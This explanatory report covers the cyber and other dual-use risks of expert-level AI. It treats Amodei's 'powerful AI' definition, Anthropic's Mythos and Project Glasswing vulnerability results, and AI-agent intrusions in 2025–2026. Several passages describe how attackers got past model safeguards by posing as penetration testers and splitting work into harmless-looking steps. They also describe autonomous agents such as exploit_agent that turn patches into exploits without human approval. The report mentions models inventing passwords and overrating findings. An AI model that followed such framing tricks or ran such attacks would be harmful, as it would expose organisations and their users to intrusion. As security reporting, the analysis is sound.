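# Cyber, biological, military and authoritarian risks of AI labour at the level of top human experts

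## What expert-level digital labour is and why it helps and harms alike

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and other data and can then write, reason and produce computer code. They increasingly sell these models as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a programming environment and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. If agents came to do computer-based work about as well as top human specialists, and their owners could run many copies at once, they would supply expert-level digital labour. A hospital could use this labour to find a drug, a criminal gang could use it to break into the hospital's computers, and a government could use it to read its citizens' mail.

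### The definition of powerful AI

The most widely known description of such a system comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Amodei calls the system "powerful AI", a term he prefers to the vaguer "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). His definition has six parts, which he repeats unchanged in a January 2026 essay.

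Amodei's description of powerful AI starts with intelligence. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. By Amodei's tests, it could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. This is a higher bar than expert-level digital labour, which only has to match a top specialist.

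The next two parts, interfaces and autonomy, would let powerful AI do work as well as give advice. It would have every interface a remote worker has, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, so it could order materials, direct experiments or give instructions to people. It could also complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification where a good employee would. It would have no body, but it could operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

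The definition also covers scale and speed. The huge cluster of chips needed to train a large model can afterwards run millions of copies of it. Each copy would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. That figure was already realistic for text in 2024, when models read a page in a couple of seconds and wrote one in about twenty. The copies could work together or on unrelated tasks, and some groups could be trained for particular jobs. Amodei summarises all this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

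### How much work, and how much result

At the low end, one million copies working at ten times human speed would do 10 million expert-years of work in a calendar year. At a hundred times human speed, the total would be 100 million. Continuous operation would multiply both totals by a little more than four, because a full-time employee works only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei uses a larger illustration of 50 million geniuses who take ten mental steps for every one that the rest of the world takes. These totals depend on the assumed speed and number of copies, and an operator might not get the maximum of both because they draw on the same chips.

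More expert-years of work do not guarantee more results, however. An air force with too few planes gains nothing from more pilots, and Amodei applies the same reasoning to intelligence. He lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Cells take time to divide, for example, and a trial of an anti-ageing drug has to wait for people to age.

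Such waiting limits how much AI can speed up a project. If a share *p* of the project's time is desk work, and AI does that work *s* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Suppose a drug project takes ten years, with four spent on desk work and six spent waiting on cells, animals and patients. AI working at a hundred times human speed would cut the four years to about two weeks. The project would still take just over six years, a speed-up of about 1.7, and a million more copies of the AI would not shorten the six years of waiting.

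More copies can run more projects in parallel, but each project still takes a minimum amount of time. This explains why, in the 2024 essay, Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of biological progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. He also expects the limits to loosen with time, for instance if AI helps to invent experiments on cells that replace slower ones on animals.

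Human rules are the limit that matters most for misuse, because they constrain legitimate users more than malicious ones. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that a drug candidate usually takes seven to eight years to get through the American and European regulators, whereas someone building a weapon in secret does not seek approval at all.

### The forecast benefits

Amodei's central forecast is that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the first five to ten years after such AI exists. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He expects the results to include prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths and cases, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years.

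The argument for the forecast starts from Amodei's estimate that about one major new tool or technique a year, such as CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A few researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiment. Many of the discoveries also came late. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but about 25 years passed before anyone saw its use for general gene editing. If most such discoveries do not depend on one another, a much larger number of talented researchers could make them at ten times the present rate. The argument depends mostly on this last step, which is Amodei's judgement from his own years in biology and has not been measured.

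Amodei was more cautious about economic growth in 2024. He described growth of 20% a year in the developing world as a "dream scenario", with half coming from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He cited the precedent of East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. Ten years at 20% would multiply an economy roughly sixfold. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that sustained growth of 10–20% a year "may be possible". He no longer limited the claim to poorer countries, but gave no new evidence for widening it.

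These are all forecasts by Amodei, who heads a company that sells the technology. He writes that everything in the 2024 essay could easily be wrong and that he did not use a rigorous method to compile his list of cures.

### One source for both

A capability is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Many technologies are dual-use, but labour is especially so because whoever directs it chooses the task.

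Software is the clearest example of how the same skill can help or harm. A programmer debugging code and an attacker both look for places where it does something its writer did not intend. When they find one, the programmer corrects it, while the attacker writes an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to break in. A chemist designing a medicine has to predict which molecules would poison the patient in order to discard them, and someone who wanted to make a poison could use the same predictions to select them. Managing a factory means securing parts, scheduling machines and catching defects, whether it makes tractors or armed drones. Amodei describes a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, which could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and general science.

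Helpful and harmful uses require overlapping but not identical skills. An attacker also needs materials, money and secrecy, and a drug company needs volunteers for its trials. But the overlap is large enough that a developer cannot just leave the dangerous skills out of a model, because a model must be able to find software flaws in order to repair them. Amodei wrote in 2024 that he saw no strong reason why AI should favour peace and democracy in the way he thinks it favours health, because it can help both sides in a conflict.

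A scarcity of expertise and of willing helpers has so far limited much of the harm. Few people have the expertise to cause mass destruction, and those who have it seldom want to. Rulers have needed soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out their orders, and these people sometimes refuse. Expert-level digital labour could give a malicious individual the skill he lacks and replace the helpers whom a ruler would otherwise have to persuade.

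### Four terms for judging the risk

Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with AI than with the other means they have, such as the internet. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measured a version of uplift in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours to make a piece of model-training software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because no group worked without either model, the pilot measured only the newer model's uplift over the older one. A similar test for misuse would compare novices using a model with novices using a search engine.

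The offence–defence balance is whether an improvement in technology helps attackers or defenders more. Amodei thinks biology favours the attacker, because a contagious agent spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for whole populations. He is more hopeful about computer security, where defenders who invest enough might keep pace.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse some requests and add classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. In some of Anthropic's models, the classifiers against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running the model. Two products that Anthropic released in November 2026 show how much depends on safeguards. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos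 models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Subscribers get Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

That arrangement works only while the developer keeps the model on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models, publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces. The developer cannot take the model back after that, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it, retrain it until it stops refusing and leave out the classifiers.

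### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

No system meets the whole definition yet, but those of late 2026 meet parts of it and come close on others. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* (November 2026) reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It also reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the proof stands, it fully meets Amodei's first test, proving unsolved theorems. The same issue calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing, so the extremely good novels that the definition also calls for are still some way off.

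The best example of long independent work comes from Anthropic itself. Hindustan Times reports that an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies for eight days, and the resulting system booted on a laptop. A thousand cooperating copies is still far short of millions, and companies choose which demonstrations to publicise. On RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1.

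AI research itself is speeding up. Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026) cites Anthropic's share prospectus, which credits Claude with over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems) summarises METR's investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own work probably explains most of the gain. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

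AI models look less capable in tests on ordinary jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research institute that published the test. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models that lead its index of capabilities. The business-school professor Ethan Mollick calls this unevenness "jagged AGI", a phrase Zvi quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

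The trend is even harder to measure. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated it from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR's own Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also caution, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

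In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam goes further and argues that the popular forecasts are wrong, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark and real work is messier. He relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Amodei, by contrast, wrote in June that powerful AI was likely if present trends held for only another year or two.

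These findings conflict less than they seem to. The doubling at Anthropic refers to scores on a capabilities index, while Hong and Naam look at finished work, and Hong's test shows that a model can lead the index and still fall short at the job. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, which has published less about its internal use than OpenAI has. On present evidence, the view that progress is slower is the better guide to when AI could run a whole laboratory or factory. It is less reassuring about computer security, where a model's strongest skill is the one an attacker needs and there are almost no physical obstacles.

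## Finding software flaws: Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of security flaws in some of the world's most widely used software. The company withheld the model from general sale and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their code before attackers had anything similar. The results so far are an early test of Amodei's hope that defenders in computer security can keep pace with attackers.

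### The life of a software flaw

A software flaw begins as a programmer's mistake and can go unnoticed for decades. While the software's makers don't know about it, it is called a zero-day vulnerability, because they have had zero days to fix it. An attacker who finds the flaw will write an exploit, while someone who wants it fixed will report it privately to the code's maintainers, who will write a patch to correct it. The flaw remains on each computer until its owner installs the patch.

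People who find a software flaw usually keep the details secret at first. The convention is to publish them 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. Publishing the details helps users understand why they should update, but it also shows attackers where to look.

AI speeds up finding software flaws the most, because reading code closely for mistakes used to take a rare specialist. It also speeds up writing exploits and, to a lesser degree, patches. But someone still has to confirm that a reported flaw is real and that the patch breaks nothing else, and then millions of users have to install it. These steps limit how much AI speeds up defenders' work, while attackers skip nearly all of them.

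### What Mythos Preview found

The announcement of 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), claims that a few weeks of searching turned up thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described a small number in detail and wrote that the model had found nearly all of these without human steering. It singled out three examples, which the maintainers had already patched:

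- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls. An attacker could crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which countless other programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.
- Several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers. The model combined them so that someone with an ordinary user account could take complete control of the machine.

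For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match proves that Anthropic had written the description by the date it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

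### What outsiders confirmed and disputed

The most useful evidence comes from the people who had to fix the flaws. Anthropic's second *Project Glasswing* post (2026), published on 22 May, reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical in severity, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks.

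Anthropic later offered open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, a free scan by its models. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, signed up and received 372 reports. Writing as pancake, he says in *Myths in R2Land* (2026) that he could test every report and found no false positives. Earlier in the year, he had already fixed all the bugs found through OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak.

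The results were worse for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that of five findings from Mythos, one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. His November follow-up, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), adds that the curl project refused to accept 19 of 34 later reports as vulnerabilities. A reported bug can be real but harmless, for instance if an attacker cannot reach that part of the code.

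Claude also overrates how serious its findings are. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Anthropic also reports that by May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model considered serious. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but only 1,094 (62.4%) as serious.

The public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps for its open-source findings gives a higher figure, with outside security firms confirming 94.2% of reviewed findings as valid. VulnCheck questions this figure, having counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The dashboard's definitions partly explain the discrepancy, because a bug counts as valid even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainer never intends to fix it. The percentage therefore measures whether the bugs exist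 and is a much weaker guide to how many of the reports were useful.

The security expert Bruce Schneier has a more basic objection. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on his blog, he writes that the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models is "just not true", and he criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic's May post concedes that many public models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but the company claims that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated flaws and exploiting them. Red Hot Cyber, an Italian security site, reports that the model produces working exploits on the first attempt 72% of the time, against 0% for the previous Opus model. If Schneier is right about finding flaws and Anthropic is right about exploiting them, keeping Mythos off the market denies attackers its ability to exploit flaws, but they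 can still use other models to find them.

### Who may use the model

Project Glasswing began with 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws the partners had fixed.

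In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many of them supply power, water or healthcare. That month Anthropic also released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to vetted users, and Fable 5, a public version that blocked much security work. On 12 June it suspended the partners' access to both after the US government issued an export control directive. Mythos 5 was available again by August, but the suspension showed that defenders who depend on one company's model can suddenly lose access to it.

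In August, Anthropic began letting customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they could not type instructions to the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer because users who cannot instruct the model cannot ask it for an exploit. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

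In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) merged Glasswing with an older scheme for vetted security professionals. The new programme has three tiers above ordinary access:

| Access | Who can have it | What the models help with |
|---|---|---|
| General | Any customer | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, finding flaws in the customer's own source code |
| Defense | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Also investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software and confirming that flaws are real |
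| Red Team | Organisations only | Also simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test, though ransomware stays blocked |
| Specialized | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government | Also testing power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |

Anthropic tested the access tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multi-stage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt for a user without special access. With Defense access, they intervened in 46 attempts, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team access, they never intervened, and the model completed 34 of the 50. Every tier used the same model, so a criminal who passed the vetting for a Red Team account could use nearly all of its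 skill.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) and Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter report that by June OpenAI was vetting researchers and organisations for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. OpenAI loosened the limits on a model that the public could already use, whereas Anthropic at first kept Mythos Preview from the public. Since Fable 5 came out, the two companies' arrangements have been much the same.

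Both companies decide who gets the strongest defensive tools. Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, asks in IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings* whether AI companies should set the terms of partnerships that governments have traditionally helped to run. She also questions how much organisations with little money will benefit. A small water company may get access to the model but have nobody who can act on the flaws it finds.

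### How many flaws have patches

The first public report came on 22 May, halfway through the promised 90 days. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which covers flaws of every severity, recorded 1,596 reports to 281 projects, and 97 patches.

By 2 November the dashboard showed 5,087 reports to 680 projects and 629 patches. The share of reports with a patch had risen from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had also grown, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Anthropic's first explanation in May, that the 90 days had only just begun, can no longer account for the older reports. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the 967 are probably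 duplicates or false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

Anthropic also keeps a ledger of individual findings, in which Garrity of VulnCheck counted only 217 marked as fixed. He calculates that Anthropic has added nearly 12,000 findings to it since September but just 15 fixes. The dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629, so the two records do not match. Both show far more flaws found than fixed.

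Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. This is probably too low, because an average over finished patches leaves out the slow ones, and 455 of the 530 serious flaws were still unpatched. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) cites research that found an average of about 55 days for serious flaws in business applications.

The delays begin before a maintainer hears of the flaw. By November, Claude had produced 37,966 candidate findings. The outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had gone on to maintainers. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 without this independent review, sometimes at their request. The maintainers then have to check these findings themselves, and they have little time for it. Several told Anthropic in the spring that they needed it to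 send reports more slowly.

Many important projects have hardly any staff. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a survey of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. The maintainer of radare2 looks after more than a million lines of code alone, as a hobby, and his project's policy is to fix and publish any known vulnerability within 24 hours. He received all 372 reports in one email. Michał Górny, who packages software for the Gentoo version of Linux, writes in *The next circle of security hell* (2026) that even after discarding the junk reports, maintainers have to work out how much each remaining one matters and whether the suggested fix causes new problems. He warns that rushed patches may make things worse.

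Companies repair their own code faster, partly because they can pay people to do it. Business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Microsoft fixed 1,093 flaws in November, compared with about 100 a month a year ago, and has shipped over 5,100 patches this year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Microsoft gives AI much of the credit for finding and fixing the flaws.

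Yet large organisations have backlogs too. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scanning added 5,500 by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) puts the number of patches at about 9,300, or one for every 14 of the almost 135,000 flaws. One patch can repair several flaws, so the true gap may be smaller. The partner figures come from only 33 organisations, and outsiders cannot check them against a public ledger.

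### Whether defenders gain in the end

Anthropic expects defenders to have the advantage eventually. A company can scan its code before release, when no attacker has seen it, and any flaw it removes at that stage never needs a patch. The company also has the full source code, while an attacker often has only the finished program. As developers clean up old code and check new code, fewer flaws should remain.

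Defenders will have to scan their software again with every new generation of models, however, because each stronger model may find flaws that the last one missed. Mythos Preview found ten times as many flaws in Firefox as the previous model had, and radare2 still had 372 after its maintainer had fixed everything from an earlier AI search. Ideally, defenders would scan before attackers can use the new model. This is the best argument for restricted release, but it means that defenders need a head start with every generation, not just one.

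Attackers and defenders may also find the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely, has several times seen a second researcher independently discover a flaw that AI tools had already identified. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the team will now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. If such overlap is common, each patch matters more and each week of delay is more dangerous, because an attacker would probably find the same flaw.

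A patch can help attackers, because in open-source projects the correction is often visible to everyone before users can install it. *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (InfoQ, 2026) summarises an article in which the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn such public clues into working exploits, which makes a period of secrecy much less useful. Some projects also correct a flaw in the code they are developing but forget to correct the version that people run. The security researcher Roi Nisimi discusses these gaps with Bressers (2026) in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*. Searching for them used to be very hard and has become easy.

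Installing patches also takes time. Kumari cites a study in which flaws in third-party components had a "half-life" of 358 days, meaning organisations took almost a year to fix half of them. One reason is the amount of work involved. IBM and Red Hat modelled a flaw in a single common component that affected 285,000 business applications, and estimated that repairing it would take 5.7 million hours of engineering, or 20 hours per application. Industrial equipment is even harder to update, because stopping it can interrupt a vital service. Devices whose makers have gone out of business or dropped support may never receive a patch.

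How much this matters depends on when other companies have similarly capable models. Anthropic predicted in June that many AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Nobody could undo an open-weight release. On that forecast, such models would arrive between December 2026 and June 2027, roughly 240 to 420 days after Glasswing began. If organisations fix flaws at a constant rate with a half-life of 358 days, the share still open after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/358). Between 44% and 63% of the third-party flaws they knew about in April would still be open when the rival models arrived. Organisations probably fix the most dangerous flaws faster, but the calculation leaves out flaws that nobody has yet reported to them.

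The number of flaws that attackers use is much smaller. Hackaday notes that of roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities added to the public CVE catalogue this year, only about 200 are on the US government's list of those known to be exploited. VulnCheck traced 442 catalogue entries to Anthropic and found evidence of attacks on two. These figures leave out undetected attacks, and they are low partly because exploits used to take a lot of work, which Mythos-class models reduce. Still, a defender who cannot install thousands of patches can start with those for the 200 flaws known to be exploited.

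On this evidence, the makers of browsers, operating systems and cloud services have the best chance of gaining from AI, since they own their code, employ people to repair it and can push updates to users. A hospital with old equipment that runs other people's software has few of these advantages. For the next year or two, its security will depend more on how quickly patches reach its machines than on how many flaws Claude finds.

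## Intrusions carried out by AI agents, 2025–2026

Attackers can break into most networks without finding a new flaw. The intrusions AI agents have carried out so far mostly relied on stolen passwords and flaws that already had a patch. In the best-documented cases, which run from September 2025 to November 2026, the human part of an attack shrank from a handful of decisions per target to one short instruction for hundreds of targets.

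### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for letting Claude write and run programs. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) summarises the findings Anthropic published that November. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded with a small number of them. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

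Several copies of Claude Code worked together to scan networks, write exploits, collect passwords and sort the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only a handful of times per target. If those shares also describe working time, the same hackers could run only five to ten times as many intrusions as before, however fast Claude was, because each intrusion still needed some of their time.

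The hackers spent part of that time deceiving the model. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and presented the attack as a routine test, in small steps that each looked harmless. The trick worked because security firms do attack their clients' networks, with permission, to find weaknesses, and a single step of this penetration testing can look exactly like part of a criminal attack.

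Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a discovery. Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* quotes Anthropic's admission that the hackers had to check everything the model claimed to have found.

Anthropic is the only source for the 80–90% figure, and it did not name the victims, so outsiders could not check the account with them. The security company Recorded Future (2026) wrote in February that 2025 was "not a breakout year for AI-driven cyber operations", and placed most observed use of AI malware at an early stage on its own maturity scale. Both accounts can be right, since one campaign by a state-sponsored group is little evidence of what ordinary criminals are doing. But there was at least one earlier criminal case. Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI in large-scale cybercrime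 attempt* (2025) describes a hacker who used Claude Code to extort at least 17 companies in the summer of 2025.

### From assistant to operator

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described how AI had made attackers more productive at scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but their own errors probably interfered with the plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

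By the summer, some attackers were leaving agents to work alone. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a case that Palo Alto Networks published on 30 July. A Chinese-speaking operator sent his agent one instruction through Telegram. The agent then compared software products by how severe their flaws were and how many people used them, and chose a new target itself. It also exposed its own files to the internet, a mistake that a competent human would probably have avoided, and this let the researchers see the whole operation.

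In another case, which Google's incident responders investigated in the second quarter, an attacker using AI agents planned, built and ran a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. The agents dealt with technical problems as they arose, and the attacker obtained thousands of credentials. However, Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported in September that Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

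That changed with Google's next report, on 16 November. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes a system called exploit_agent, which analysts found on a server that its operator had left exposed. The system does what Madhavapeddy warned agents can do, which is to turn public clues about a flaw into an attack. When a popular web application announces a patch, exploit_agent compares the code before and after, looks for the flaw that the patch corrects, drafts an exploit and runs it, without needing a person's approval at any step.

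It is less clear how well the system works. The server held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not say how many victims there were or establish that exploit_agent's exploits had led to the thefts. A comment in the system's configuration described it as a pilot.

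OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* cites stronger evidence of speed from the same Google report. At the end of August, researchers used AI to produce working exploits within a day for two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Four days later, an attacker who had probably also used AI launched exploits for the same flaws against hundreds of organisations.

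### ARTEX

Three days before Google's report, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free program for automated penetration testing. A developer known as Autumn-27 had published it in July, and criminals and spies were using it by August. ARTEX relies on AI models from other companies. It divides an attack into tasks and passes them to several agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers mostly choose the Chinese company DeepSeek's Flash models, which are capable and cheap and have no observable guardrails when the user presents the work as a test.

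The FBI wrote that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access, meaning an administrator's powers, in under three hours. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that these were the fastest cases. The security company Kaspersky saw attackers with a similar tool, CyberStrikeAI, take three to four days to gain control of school and college networks in Africa and Latin America.

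iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists the main ARTEX cases. One attacker combined it with Claude Code against three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. South Korean police arrested seven members of a gang that had attacked more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX, and stolen about 8.2 million records. A Chinese espionage group called Vapor Panda used it against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries.

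In October, attackers who had compromised the backup service of ConnectWise, a supplier of management software, targeted more than 2,250 of its customers. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that this figure, which appears in the alert, counts attempted sign-ins, although some reports describe it as access to all of those customers. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 customers whom the attackers had compromised.

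Autumn-27 took ARTEX down on 8 October, but copies and a paid edition still circulate. By early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet, though nobody knows how many belong to criminals.

### What an intrusion costs

Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found about two dozen exposed copies of Cairn, another free program for running agents, in malicious use and watched what their owners were doing. *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describes the most active of these hackers. From 25 September, this hacker's agents attacked more than 1,200 sites, mainly online shops, and broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including Deere, Cummins and SharkNinja. The hacker's instructions to the agents were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long.

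Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. That is about $4 for each site attacked and $50 for each company breached. A successful break-in typically took 23 hours, so a hundred would take 2,300 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* reports that the agents spent about as long on the sites where they failed. If so, the total was about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 working years, at 18 cents an hour.

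The $5,000 is an estimate of what the break-ins cost, excluding the hacker's own time and equipment. The break-ins did not necessarily earn the hacker any money. Reuters could not determine how much data the hacker took, if any. Deere had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the site involved held only product support pages.

Even so, the low price matters because most attempts fail:

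| Campaign | Attacked | Known to be breached | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | About 30 organisations | "A small number" | Unknown |
| Hacker using Cairn, 2026 | Over 1,200 sites | Over 100 companies | About 8% |
| ConnectWise customers, 2026 | Over 2,250 | At least 162 | About 7% |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | Over 200 organisations | At least 9 | About 4% |

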